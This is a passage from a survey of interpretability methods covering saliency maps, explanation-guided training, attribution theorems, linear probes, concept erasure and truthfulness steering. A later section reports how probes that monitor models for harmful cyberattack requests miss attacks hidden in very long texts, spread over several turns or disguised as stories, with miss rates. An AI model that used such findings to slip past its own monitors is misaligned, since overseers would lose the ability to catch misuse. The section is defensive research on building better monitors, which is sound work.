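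The rankings also conflict with the results of a different kind of test. Binder and colleagues covered parts of images with blurred patches and measured the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation identified influential regions much better than plain or integrated gradients did.

Given these objections, the test can only rule out a method, and only on a task where the maps should differ. A map that changes may still be wrong, since a map of noise would change too. Researchers continue to run the test routinely on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

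### Penalising the wrong reasons

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) used plain input gradients as explanations when training models. They reasoned that if explanations describe a model's behaviour faithfully, making them match expert knowledge should bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge. The faithfulness of the explanations is the interpretive claim, and the expected change in behaviour is the design assumption.

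Their method needs a mask $A$, in which a person marks irrelevant parts of an input with 1 and everything else with 0. The training loss is

$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} + \underbrace{\lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} + \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

Here $n$ counts examples, $d$ counts parts of the input, and $k$ counts classes. The correct label is $y$, and the predicted probability is $\hat{y}$. The first term is the usual classification loss, and the last keeps the weights $\theta$ small. The middle term grows when the prediction is sensitive to anything inside the mask. Ross and colleagues shrink gradients in irrelevant areas rather than enlarge them in relevant ones, because even a relevant input can have a small gradient when the model is confident.

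To test the method, they added a grey square to a corner of each MNIST digit. The shade of the square revealed the digit in training but was random in testing. An ordinary network scored 55% on the test pictures, compared with 96% for the same network on normal MNIST. Training with the squares masked restored the normal accuracy.

Another experiment gives some evidence that the position of the mask mattered. In a set of tiny coloured pictures, a model could use either of two rules, one based on the corners and the other on the top row. It always learned the corner rule without a mask, but learned the top-row rule when Ross and colleagues penalised the corners strongly enough.

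They also noted that a mask covering the whole input can improve generalisation, because it makes the model less sensitive to everything. An improvement on a realistic task could therefore come from this general effect rather than from the knowledge in the mask. The penalty acts only on gradients at the training examples, so a model's output could be flat around each example and still respond to larger changes in the masked area.

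### Teaching a model where people look

Visual question answering seemed a natural use for the idea, because a model can often guess the answer without using the picture. In the usual training data, "tennis" is the answer to about 40% of questions beginning "what sport". The VQA-CP benchmark exposes such guessing because the common answers in its test set differ from those in its training set.

In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned UpDn, a model that first detects objects and other regions in a picture and represents each as a vector. For about 6% of the data, they had maps of where people looked. These maps came from participants who sharpened parts of a blurred picture until they could answer the question about it. The researchers used the maps to compute a human importance score for each region. The model's own score for a region $r$, written $\alpha_r$, is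 the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the entries of the region's vector.

HINT, short for Human Importance-aware Network Tuning, looks for pairs of regions that the model and the human scores rank in opposite orders. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of such pairs, the loss is

$$L_{\text{HINT}} = \sum_{(r',r)\in\mathcal{S}} |\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r| + \lambda L_{\text{task}}$$

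where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss for answering questions. Since $\alpha$ is already a gradient, training has to compute the gradient of a gradient, and the update can affect every weight in the network.

HINT raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.49% to 46.73%. It also raised accuracy slightly on VQA v2, a benchmark with similar answers in training and testing. When Selvaraju and colleagues applied the same loss to attention weights instead of gradients, accuracy on VQA-CP did not improve.

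To explain the difference, they hid one region at a time and measured how the answer's score changed. Gradients had a rank correlation of 0.48 with this change, while attention had only 0.10. This tested the interpretive claim, but it did not establish that HINT's gain came from directing the model to the right regions.

SCR, introduced by Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, uses almost the same gradient score. It starts with a set of objects $\mathcal{I}$ that probably includes the relevant one. Its first added term is

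$$L_{\text{infl}} = \min_{i\in\mathcal{I}} \sum_{j\notin\mathcal{I}} \max\big(S(a,v_j) - S(a,v_i),\,0\big)$$

where $S(a,v_i)$ is the sensitivity of the correct answer $a$ to object $i$. The term is zero when some object in the set matters at least as much as every object outside it. A second term acts on wrong answers that the model prefers to the right one. If the model calls a bathroom a bedroom, for example, training reduces the influence of the sink on the answer "bedroom".

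SCR reached 49.5% on VQA-CP when the relevant objects came from people's written explanations, 49.1% when they came from human attention maps, and 48.5% when they came from the nouns in each question and its answer. Wu and Mooney presented the last option as a way to avoid the cost of human annotation, but the small drop was also an early sign that the quality of the annotations might not matter much.

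### Similar gains from irrelevant and random regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, retrained both methods with deliberately bad guidance. For irrelevant regions, they reversed the human scores, so that the least important region became the most important. For random regions, they drew each score at random, either once or again in every pass through the data. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs:

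| Regions used as guidance | HINT, VQA-CP | SCR, VQA-CP | HINT, VQA v2 | SCR, VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn alone) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random, drawn once | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Random, redrawn every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

On VQA-CP, every kind of guidance gave a gain of 8 to 9 points, and the choice of regions changed the result by at most 0.2 points. HINT models trained with relevant guidance and with bad guidance were both right or both wrong on about 90% of the questions.

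Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the gains came from regularisation, meaning anything that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Accuracy on the VQA-CP training set fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. They suggest that the extra loss made the models forget which answers were common in training. Forgetting helps on VQA-CP, where those answers are misleading, but not on VQA v2, where they remain useful.

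The gains by question type fit this explanation. In VQA-CP, "no" is the more common answer in training and "yes" in testing. HINT raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 41.1% to 65.2% with relevant regions and to about 67% with random ones. Accuracy on number questions, which often require finding and counting objects, rose only from 12.0% to 13.8% with relevant regions.

If the gain comes from regularisation, a method that uses no image regions should produce it too. Shrestha and colleagues added a loss that pushed the scores of all answers, including the right one, towards zero. When they applied it to a fixed 1% of the training questions, the model scored 48.9% on VQA-CP. It also lost less accuracy on VQA v2 than HINT or SCR did.

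HINT did change the saliency scores in the intended direction. Their rank correlation with human scores was 0.10 after training on relevant regions, about 0.05 after training on random regions, and 0.01 with no guidance. On VQA v2, HINT also scored one to two points higher with relevant regions than with bad ones, so the human maps may have helped slightly there. But even with relevant regions, 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's were most influenced by a region outside the three that people considered most relevant. Both methods improved performance on VQA-CP as claimed, but the results did not support the reason for using human guidance.

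### A reply, and later versions of the idea

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, defend these methods. They argue that the experiments rest on the false assumption that the model's input contains the relevant information. These models work from the output of an object detector, which often misses or misrepresents what is in the picture. If the detector misses a banana, for example, no guidance can make the model use it. They report that the methods can be much more effective when the input contains the relevant information during both training and testing.

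The reply could explain why good guidance had so little advantage in the earlier experiments, but not why random guidance gave an 8-point gain. The design assumption may therefore hold under better conditions, even though the original VQA-CP scores were not evidence for it.

This approach is generally called explanation-guided training, and researchers are still developing it. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) describes several recent methods that use human annotations, including one that combines masks from several annotators, and others that use none. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) instead uses saliency to choose which regions of a training image to replace when creating new examples.

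The benefits often depend on the task. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) used human annotations to train the difference between a model's maps for two classes. This raised the score for detecting synthetic faces from 0.602 with ordinary saliency-guided training to 0.651, where 0.5 is chance. It did not improve scores on the other generalisation tasks.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested directly whether better maps lead to better behaviour. They placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and added a misleading clue to the training data: a coloured square, a background that matched the label, or a colour cast over the whole picture. They tested the models on pictures where the clue was random.

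They compared two ways of using the same outline of the garment. One changed the saliency map, either by penalising importance outside the outline, much as Ross and colleagues had done, or by matching the map to the outline. The other changed only the training pictures, for instance by removing everything except the garment.

Training on the maps increased the garment's importance in them by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Changing the pictures raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. These gains are somewhat inflated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each added loss using accuracy on the same test pictures. Removing the background helped most with coloured squares and strongly misleading backgrounds, and less with colour casts, which also cover the garment.

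Human knowledge of what is relevant can therefore improve a model, but here it worked better when the researchers changed the evidence in the pictures than when they changed the maps.

### Looking for faults nobody has identified

Explanation-guided training requires someone to know which parts of the input are misleading. Ross and colleagues could see from gradient maps that their network was using the grey squares, but they had put the squares there. A developer looking for unknown faults in a model has a harder task.

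Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with models they had trained to rely on particular misleading signals. Saliency methods and two other kinds of explanation were ineffective when the user did not know which signal to look for, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Saliency methods also indicated that some models relied on a signal when they did not.

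*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to measure how well different kinds of explanation reveal an unknown signal, and reaches the more optimistic conclusion that some may be effective.

### A theorem about what attributions can reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on the large class of methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores for an input add up to the model's output on that input minus its average output on a baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

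A small example illustrates the problem. Take two models of a single feature,

$$f(x) = 1 + 2x, \qquad g(x) = 1 + 6x - 4x^2$$

Both models output 1 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 3 at $x = 1$, so every complete method must give the feature a score of 2 in both. But a small increase in $x$ raises the output of $f$ and lowers that of $g$. The plain gradient distinguishes the two models because it is 2 for $f$ and −2 for $g$.

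The theorem generalises this example. Suppose someone uses only a method's scores to decide which of two behaviours a model has near a given input, for example whether its output rises or falls with income. Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct decision over all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity the lowest over all models with the second. For every complete and linear method and every decision rule,

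$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A perfect rule would have a value of 1 for both. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule can achieve a better trade-off than guessing.

The result requires that the baseline includes values some distance from the input, and that the possible models are varied enough to combine either behaviour near the input with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition, but linear models do not. The theorem concerns the worst case over all these models, so it does not show that the scores are useless for a typical trained network.

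Bilodeau and colleagues also tested, on eight standard datasets, whether the scores showed which way a feature changed the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

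Ross and colleagues, HINT and SCR all used plain gradients, which are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients can reliably detect whether a model is sensitive to a sufficiently small change. But the image experiments used larger changes, up to 10% of a pixel's range in either direction, and gradients did not predict their effects well.

The paper recommends answering precise questions by querying the model directly. For example, a developer can test whether any of 10 pixels in a watermark affects the output by changing them many times and recording the output. If the output cannot change faster than the input, about 20,000 queries give an over 90% chance of detecting an effect of more than 1% from a 5% change, with no false alarms.

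More recently, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proved that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are correlated. The core argument relies on the fact that equally good models can depend on different features. It takes four lines, and the proof checker Lean has verified it.

### Five methods, one DNA sequence

Biologists use similar scores to find which parts of a DNA sequence matter to a model's prediction. In *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) compared five methods, including integrated gradients, on three large models that predicted whether a protein would bind to a stretch of DNA. Such proteins recognise short patterns called motifs, and the researchers knew where the motif was in more than 88,000 sequences.

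The methods often disagreed about the same prediction. The highest average rank correlation between any two was 0.373, and one pair's was slightly negative. The pair that agreed most on the 20 most important positions had an overlap score of 0.494, or about 13 shared positions.

How well the methods found the motif depended on the protein. In one of the models, all five methods usually found at least half of it for CTCF, a protein with a long, distinctive motif. The typical overlap was only 0.2 to 0.4 for MAX, which the researchers had also chosen as an easy case, and close to zero for SP1 and TBP, which bind in regions with an unusual mix of DNA letters.

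A method that misses the motif may still describe the model correctly, because the model may have learned to rely on something else. To test this, Zhou and colleagues masked the positions each method scored highest and measured the effect on the prediction. For SP1 and TBP, the prediction barely changed, whichever method chose the positions. They conclude that no method reliably identified what the model was using. But the model may have relied on the overall mix of letters, in which case no small set of positions would matter much.

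Few studies in the field would detect such disagreements. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to extract information from 3,575 genomics papers published between 2010 and 2025, and checked a sample of 100 by hand. They found that 86% of the papers used only one interpretability method. Nearly half judged the results by eye, and most reported only one to three successful examples. Only 2.81% tested an interpretation in the laboratory.

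## Linear probes as guides for removing concepts and steering models

Researchers use linear probes to find out what information a model's activations contain, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a statement is true. Some methods then remove a property, such as a person's gender, by deleting the direction in which a probe found it. Others steer a model by changing its activations where probes are most accurate. Both kinds of method depend on more than the probe's accuracy. Companies also use probes to flag harmful requests, which only requires the probe to predict well.

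### What a probe's accuracy measures

To train a probe, researchers run a model on labelled examples, save the activations at one place and fit a classifier to them. The model's own weights stay fixed. For a property $z$ with two values, a linear probe computes

$$p(z=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the activation vector and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$. The vector $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe's answer depends only on how far $h$ lies along it.

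High accuracy on new examples shows only that a linear classifier can read the property, not that the model's later layers use it. Similarly, someone might learn to tell from the handwriting on a prescription whether the doctor is left-handed, but the pharmacist doesn't need that information to fill it.

A probe may also owe its accuracy to its own training rather than to anything the model has worked out. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, an early language model, with probes that assigned each word one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they gave every distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

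| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP memorised arbitrary tags almost as well as it learned real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Measuring selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

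*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that activations may also contain information that helps a probe learn random tags. Activations that make a word easy to identify also make its random tag easier to learn. The paper's own probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective of the probes compared, although other experiments in the paper had suggested the opposite.

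Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help it recover an answer. Earlier positions helped more often, so a probe could score well using only the position. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed their controls.

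### Deleting the direction a probe finds

A program that sorts job applications should not use the applicant's gender, but the language model that supplies its input may encode it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed removing such information with INLP, short for Iterative Nullspace Projection. It trains a linear probe for gender and then deletes the part of every activation vector that lies along the probe's direction:

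$$P = I - \frac{w w^\top}{\lVert w \rVert^2}, \qquad h' = P h$$

Since $w \cdot h' = 0$, this probe now gives the same answer for every $h$. Another probe may still predict gender from a different direction, so INLP trains a new one on the projected vectors, projects out its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe does better than guessing.

The interpretive claim is that the activations encode gender along the directions the probes find, and the design assumption is that deleting those directions removes information about gender and little else.

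Ravfogel and colleagues first tested INLP on word embeddings, which are fixed vectors for words. A linear classifier initially separated male-biased from female-biased words perfectly, but after 35 rounds of INLP its accuracy was 49.3%. A small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%, which they expected because INLP targets only linear classifiers. They also compared ten rounds of INLP with deleting ten directions that people had chosen, such as the difference between "he" and "she". Linear accuracy fell to 54.4% with INLP but only to 80.7% with the hand-picked directions, so probes were a better guide than intuition for hiding gender from a linear classifier.

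A classifier then predicted people's professions from BERT's representations of their biographies. It identified the profession correctly at different rates for men and women in the same job. INLP roughly halved the average difference, from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

In another experiment, the classifier judged whether tweets were happy or sad, and the property to remove was whether the author wrote in African American or Standard American English. Ravfogel and colleagues varied how closely dialect and sentiment were linked:

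| African American English among happy tweets | Accuracy before INLP | Accuracy after INLP |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 70% | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.67 |

Some loss of accuracy is intended, because a classifier trained on unbalanced data does better by using dialect. But the classifier still reached 0.76 when dialect didn't help, so the drop to 0.66 and 0.67 suggests that INLP also removed information about sentiment.

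### Removal as a test of use

INLP also offered a way to find out whether a model uses what a probe can read. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical properties from BERT's last layer and measured how well it could still predict words. If BERT relied on a property, its predictions should get worse. Deleting any part of an activation can do damage, so they also deleted the same number of random directions. All figures except the number of directions are percentages:

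| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After INLP | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 133 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Elazar and colleagues trained a probe that found the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. But removing this information from the model did not harm its performance. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, although six is a small sample.

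In these tests, the input included the word BERT had to predict. When that word was hidden, as in most of BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start and end lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, slightly more than random deletion did. So BERT may make some use of phrase boundaries after all.

### When a probe's direction mixes two properties

Deleting random directions is a weak control if the probe's direction also contains a second, useful property, because random deletions are unlikely to damage that property as much. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe's direction is likely to mix properties in this way whenever the concept and the task are correlated.

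A small example shows how it happens. Suppose a representation has two entries, $t$ for profession and $g$ for gender. A classifier calls people doctors if $t$ is positive and nurses if it is negative, and ignores $g$. The data contain four groups:

| Group | Share | $(t, g)$ | After one projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male doctors | 40% | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Female nurses | 40% | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
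| Male nurses | 10% | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Female doctors | 10% | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

A gender probe could be perfectly accurate using $g$ alone. But many training procedures prefer the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest example. A probe that reads only $g$ has a margin of 1. A probe that reads $t + g$ is also perfectly accurate, and its margin is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Training therefore gives $w = (1, 1)$, and the projection is

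$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & -1/2 \\ -1/2 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (t, g) \mapsto \left(\frac{t-g}{2},\ \frac{g-t}{2}\right)$$

Male doctors and female nurses, who make up 80% of the data, now have the same vector, so no classifier can tell them apart. The profession classifier now also depends on gender, because its input is $(t-g)/2$. For someone with $t = 1$, changing $g$ from −3 to 3 changes this input from 2 to −1 and flips the prediction from doctor to nurse. Gender can still be partly predicted from the people whose vectors are not zero, so INLP would run a second round and delete the only direction left. Deleting $g$ alone would have preserved $t$, but training did not lead to that direction.

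Kumar and colleagues proved more generally that a maximum-margin probe for a concept also uses the task's features when those features separate the examples closest to the ideal boundary. This happens even if the concept's own features predict the concept perfectly. The first projection then damages the task's features, and later projections cannot repair them. The proof assumes that the concept and the task occupy separate entries of the representation, which should make it easy to remove the concept cleanly.

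Their experiments on real text did not need that assumption. They trained each classifier on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so that it could not learn to use the concept. Removing the concept should have made no difference. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". INLP eventually reduced this classifier to guessing at every level of correlation they tried between the concept and the task, except when the two were uncorrelated. Two classifiers for tweets fell below 60% accuracy in the same way.

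Users of INLP can stop early, when task accuracy begins to fall. In an artificial text task where the concept and task labels agreed in 80% of examples, stopping at that point left a classifier that relied more on the concept than before. Changing the concept in the text changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

These classifiers stayed fixed during the removal, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues retrain the last layer afterwards, which may recover some accuracy. Amnesic probing's main test cannot use this remedy, because the fall in accuracy is its evidence that the model used the concept. Yet Kumar and colleagues' classifiers lost accuracy after the removal of a concept they had never used. Elazar and colleagues had partly anticipated this problem. They gave BERT the correct labels for the deleted property, retrained its final step and found that accuracy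 recovered for most properties, but they acknowledged that the labels might have helped BERT compensate for the loss of other information.

### A narrower claim with a proof

INLP was meant to find and delete the directions that hold a concept. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, guarantees only that no linear predictor can use the edited activations to predict the concept better than it could without them, and that the edit changes the activations as little as possible.

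The proof depends on the average activation vector of each class. If men and women have the same average, a linear predictor's average output is also the same for both. The usual training losses are convex, so replacing the outputs within each class with their average never increases the expected loss. A constant predictor, which ignores the activations, can therefore do at least as well as any other linear predictor. The paper also proves the converse, that if no linear predictor can improve on a constant one, the averages must be equal.

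For a concept with two classes, let $\delta$ be the difference between their averages, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations. The smallest change that makes the averages equal is

$$r(h) = h - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{+} (h - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{+} \delta}$$

where $\Sigma^{+}$ is the inverse of $\Sigma$, or its pseudoinverse if it has none. In the example of doctors and nurses, this gives

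$$r(t, g) = (t, g) - \frac{t+g}{2}\,(0.6,\ 1.4)$$

LEACE measures the same mixture $t + g$ as the probe, but subtracts along the line between the averages for men and women. Male doctors move to (0.4, −0.4), female doctors to (1.6, −1.6), female nurses to (−0.4, 0.4) and male nurses to (−1.6, 1.6). The averages for men and women are now both zero, and the sign of the first entry still identifies every doctor and nurse correctly.

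The same example shows how narrow the guarantee is. Most doctors in the data are men and most nurses are women, so guessing gender from the sign of the first entry is right 80% of the time. The proof still holds because it concerns expected loss, not accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about rankings, that a linear score can still be informative when the averages are equal. A linear classifier trained only on doctors would separate men from women perfectly, because male doctors have 0.4 in the first entry and female doctors have 1.6. Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed this risk with INLP and trained each probe on people from a single profession.

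On real biographies, LEACE lowered the accuracy of profession predictions from 79.3% to 77.3% and the difference between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the altered vectors, the difference rose to 0.158. Gender was hidden from linear predictors in both cases, so hiding it this way was not enough to make the classifier treat men and women alike.

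LEACE also changed the results of amnesic probing. Removing part-of-speech information from BERT did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP, but at layer 11 with LEACE. INLP deleted 360 dimensions over 20 rounds and still did not hide the information completely, while LEACE deleted 17. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already suggested that INLP deletes too much. It showed that one projection based on class averages hid gender in word embeddings about as well as 35 INLP projections.

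How heavily a model seems to rely on a property depends on the method used to remove it. *LEACE* reports that removing part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA-7B raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting random directions had no visible effect. An older method that offers the same linear guarantee but makes larger changes raised the loss to 3.24.

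### Steering the heads with the most accurate probes

Probes can also guide changes that strengthen a property. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make language models more truthful. They used TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Probes on LLaMA-7B's activations could often tell true answers from false ones, and were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's written answers. Li and colleagues suspected that the model had information about the truth that it did not use when answering.

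They trained a separate probe on the output of each attention head at the end of a question and answer. Many heads gave results no better than chance, while the best gave 83.3%. The method, known as ITI, ranks the heads by probe accuracy, selects the top ones and changes their outputs for every token the model writes:

$$o_h \leftarrow o_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

Here $o_h$ is the output of head $h$, $\theta_h$ is a direction associated with true answers, $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The method leaves unselected heads unchanged.

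The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model can be perfectly truthful by always declining to comment. ITI raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% for Vicuna, another model based on LLaMA. It also improved LLaMA-7B's results on three other sets of questions by 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points.

Li and colleagues tested several parts of the design. LLaMA-7B scored 30.5% without steering, 31.2% when steered along random directions, and 34.8% when steered along the probes' own directions. The direction from the average false answer to the average true answer gave 42.3%, so ITI steers along that direction and uses probes only to choose the heads. Steering every head gave only 35.4%, even with a strength chosen for that version. Li and colleagues took this as evidence for selecting heads, but they did not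 compare the selected heads with an equal number of random ones.

Wang and Veitch made that comparison on Alpaca-7B. The selected heads outperformed random ones with ITI's own edit, but random heads often did just as well with a trained edit.

At a head whose activations hardly differ between true and false answers, ITI's estimated direction will be mostly noise, so steering that head can fail even if a better edit there would succeed. For the combined outputs $o$ of all heads in a layer, Wang and Veitch's trained edit has the form

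$$o \leftarrow o + (a \cdot o)\,b$$

where $b$ is zero everywhere except at the chosen heads. They trained $a$ and $b$ on pairs of true and false answers, using an objective that makes the true answer more likely relative to the false one. They used the same training with no restriction on the heads to estimate the best achievable result.

Trained edits at the probe-chosen heads came close to that result. Wang and Veitch then tried editing 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time. Five of these single-head edits matched the unrestricted edit, and none of the five heads had high probe accuracy.

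The trained edit has an advantage over ITI's because only $b$ is confined to the chosen heads, so the strength $a \cdot o$ can depend on every head in the layer. Steering at a random head may therefore work because information from other heads sets the size of the change. This fits Wang and Veitch's conclusion that successful steering at a head is no evidence that the head holds the model's information about truth, but it makes the comparison less informative about whether the random heads contain that information.

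Probe-chosen heads kept a slight advantage when the model chose among fixed answers instead of writing its own. The results also come from one model and one set of questions. Probe accuracy remains a useful way to choose heads for someone who uses ITI as published, but it offers little guidance to someone prepared to train the edit.

### Detecting harmful requests

Wang and Veitch point out that no one could control or guarantee truthfulness by monitoring a small set of heads unless truthfulness depended on those heads. But a probe that detects harmful requests only has to separate them from harmless ones, whether or not the model uses the information the probe reads. The probe can also be nonlinear, because nobody needs to infer from its accuracy how the model represents harm.

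Probes are attractive because they add very little computation. The model already computes its activations when it answers, as *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) notes. Asking a second language model to check every request could double the computation.

A purely predictive claim still needs a test on inputs unlike the training data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious requests were more than 98% accurate on new examples from their training datasets, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. Some labelled nearly every input wrongly. The paper concludes that the probes had learned superficial patterns in the text rather than harmfulness.

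Google DeepMind faced a similar problem when it developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash using short requests and conversations of several turns. They then tested them on kinds of attack missing from the training data, including requests hidden among very large amounts of computer code. The table gives the percentage of attacks missed. Its last column is for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier:

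| Type of attack | Linear probe | Attention probe | Redesigned probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short request | 13.7 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Request in a very long text | 99.1 | 87.9 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Conversation of several turns | 63.3 | 35.9 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Request disguised as a story | 47.6 | 43.4 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

The linear probe fails on long texts because it scores every token and averages the scores. If 50 harmful tokens appear in a text of 900,000, they make up only one in 18,000 of the scores being averaged. An attention probe can give suspicious tokens more weight, but the many other tokens still dilute the signal. The redesigned probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so the length of the surrounding text matters much less.

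An attention probe trained on long texts also solved the problem, missing only 1.3% of long attacks, but training it was 22 times as expensive. The redesigned probe achieved a similar overall error using only short texts and conversations. Its scores may make it look slightly better than it is, because Kramár and colleagues selected it after comparing designs on the test data.

They also combined the probe with a language model, so that the probe classifies the clear cases and the language model checks the uncertain ones. When Gemini 2.5 Flash checked about 8% of requests, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since used this work to deploy probes in Gemini. The redesigned probe still missed more than four in ten disguised requests.

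David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used a stricter test of new inputs. They trained probes on 12 of 13 collections of harmful and ordinary requests and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each collection. They asked whether a probe works better if the model first receives a short instruction to classify the request as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activations at the end of this instruction.

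On Llama-3.1-8B, the instruction raised the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a detector ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, by 3.8 points out of 100. To test whether this gain came from naming the two categories, David and Fomin asked the model to classify the request as "A" or "B", with no meaning attached to either letter, and the gain was still 3.6 points. Adding an unrelated fact about the ocean did not help, so the instruction to classify mattered more than the categories it named. Naming the real categories had an added benefit only when the detector could raise very few false alarms.

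They do not claim that their probes read true harmfulness, and the results on unseen collections don't depend on that claim. A developer can use the instruction because it improves detection, even though the reason is still unknown.

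## Superposition and the turn from neurons to sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a property that someone has already thought of and labelled. Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would remove this limit. An SAE learns many directions from unlabelled activations, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe it as a set of linear probes without known labels. People then work out what each direction represents and use the directions to monitor or steer the model.

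Researchers who used sparse autoencoders could have used the model's own neurons instead. Much of the field had given up on neurons because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping the features. The hypothesis began as an interpretation of a few neurons in one image classifier. One of the people who had proposed that interpretation rejected it in October 2026.

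### From one image classifier to a general hypothesis

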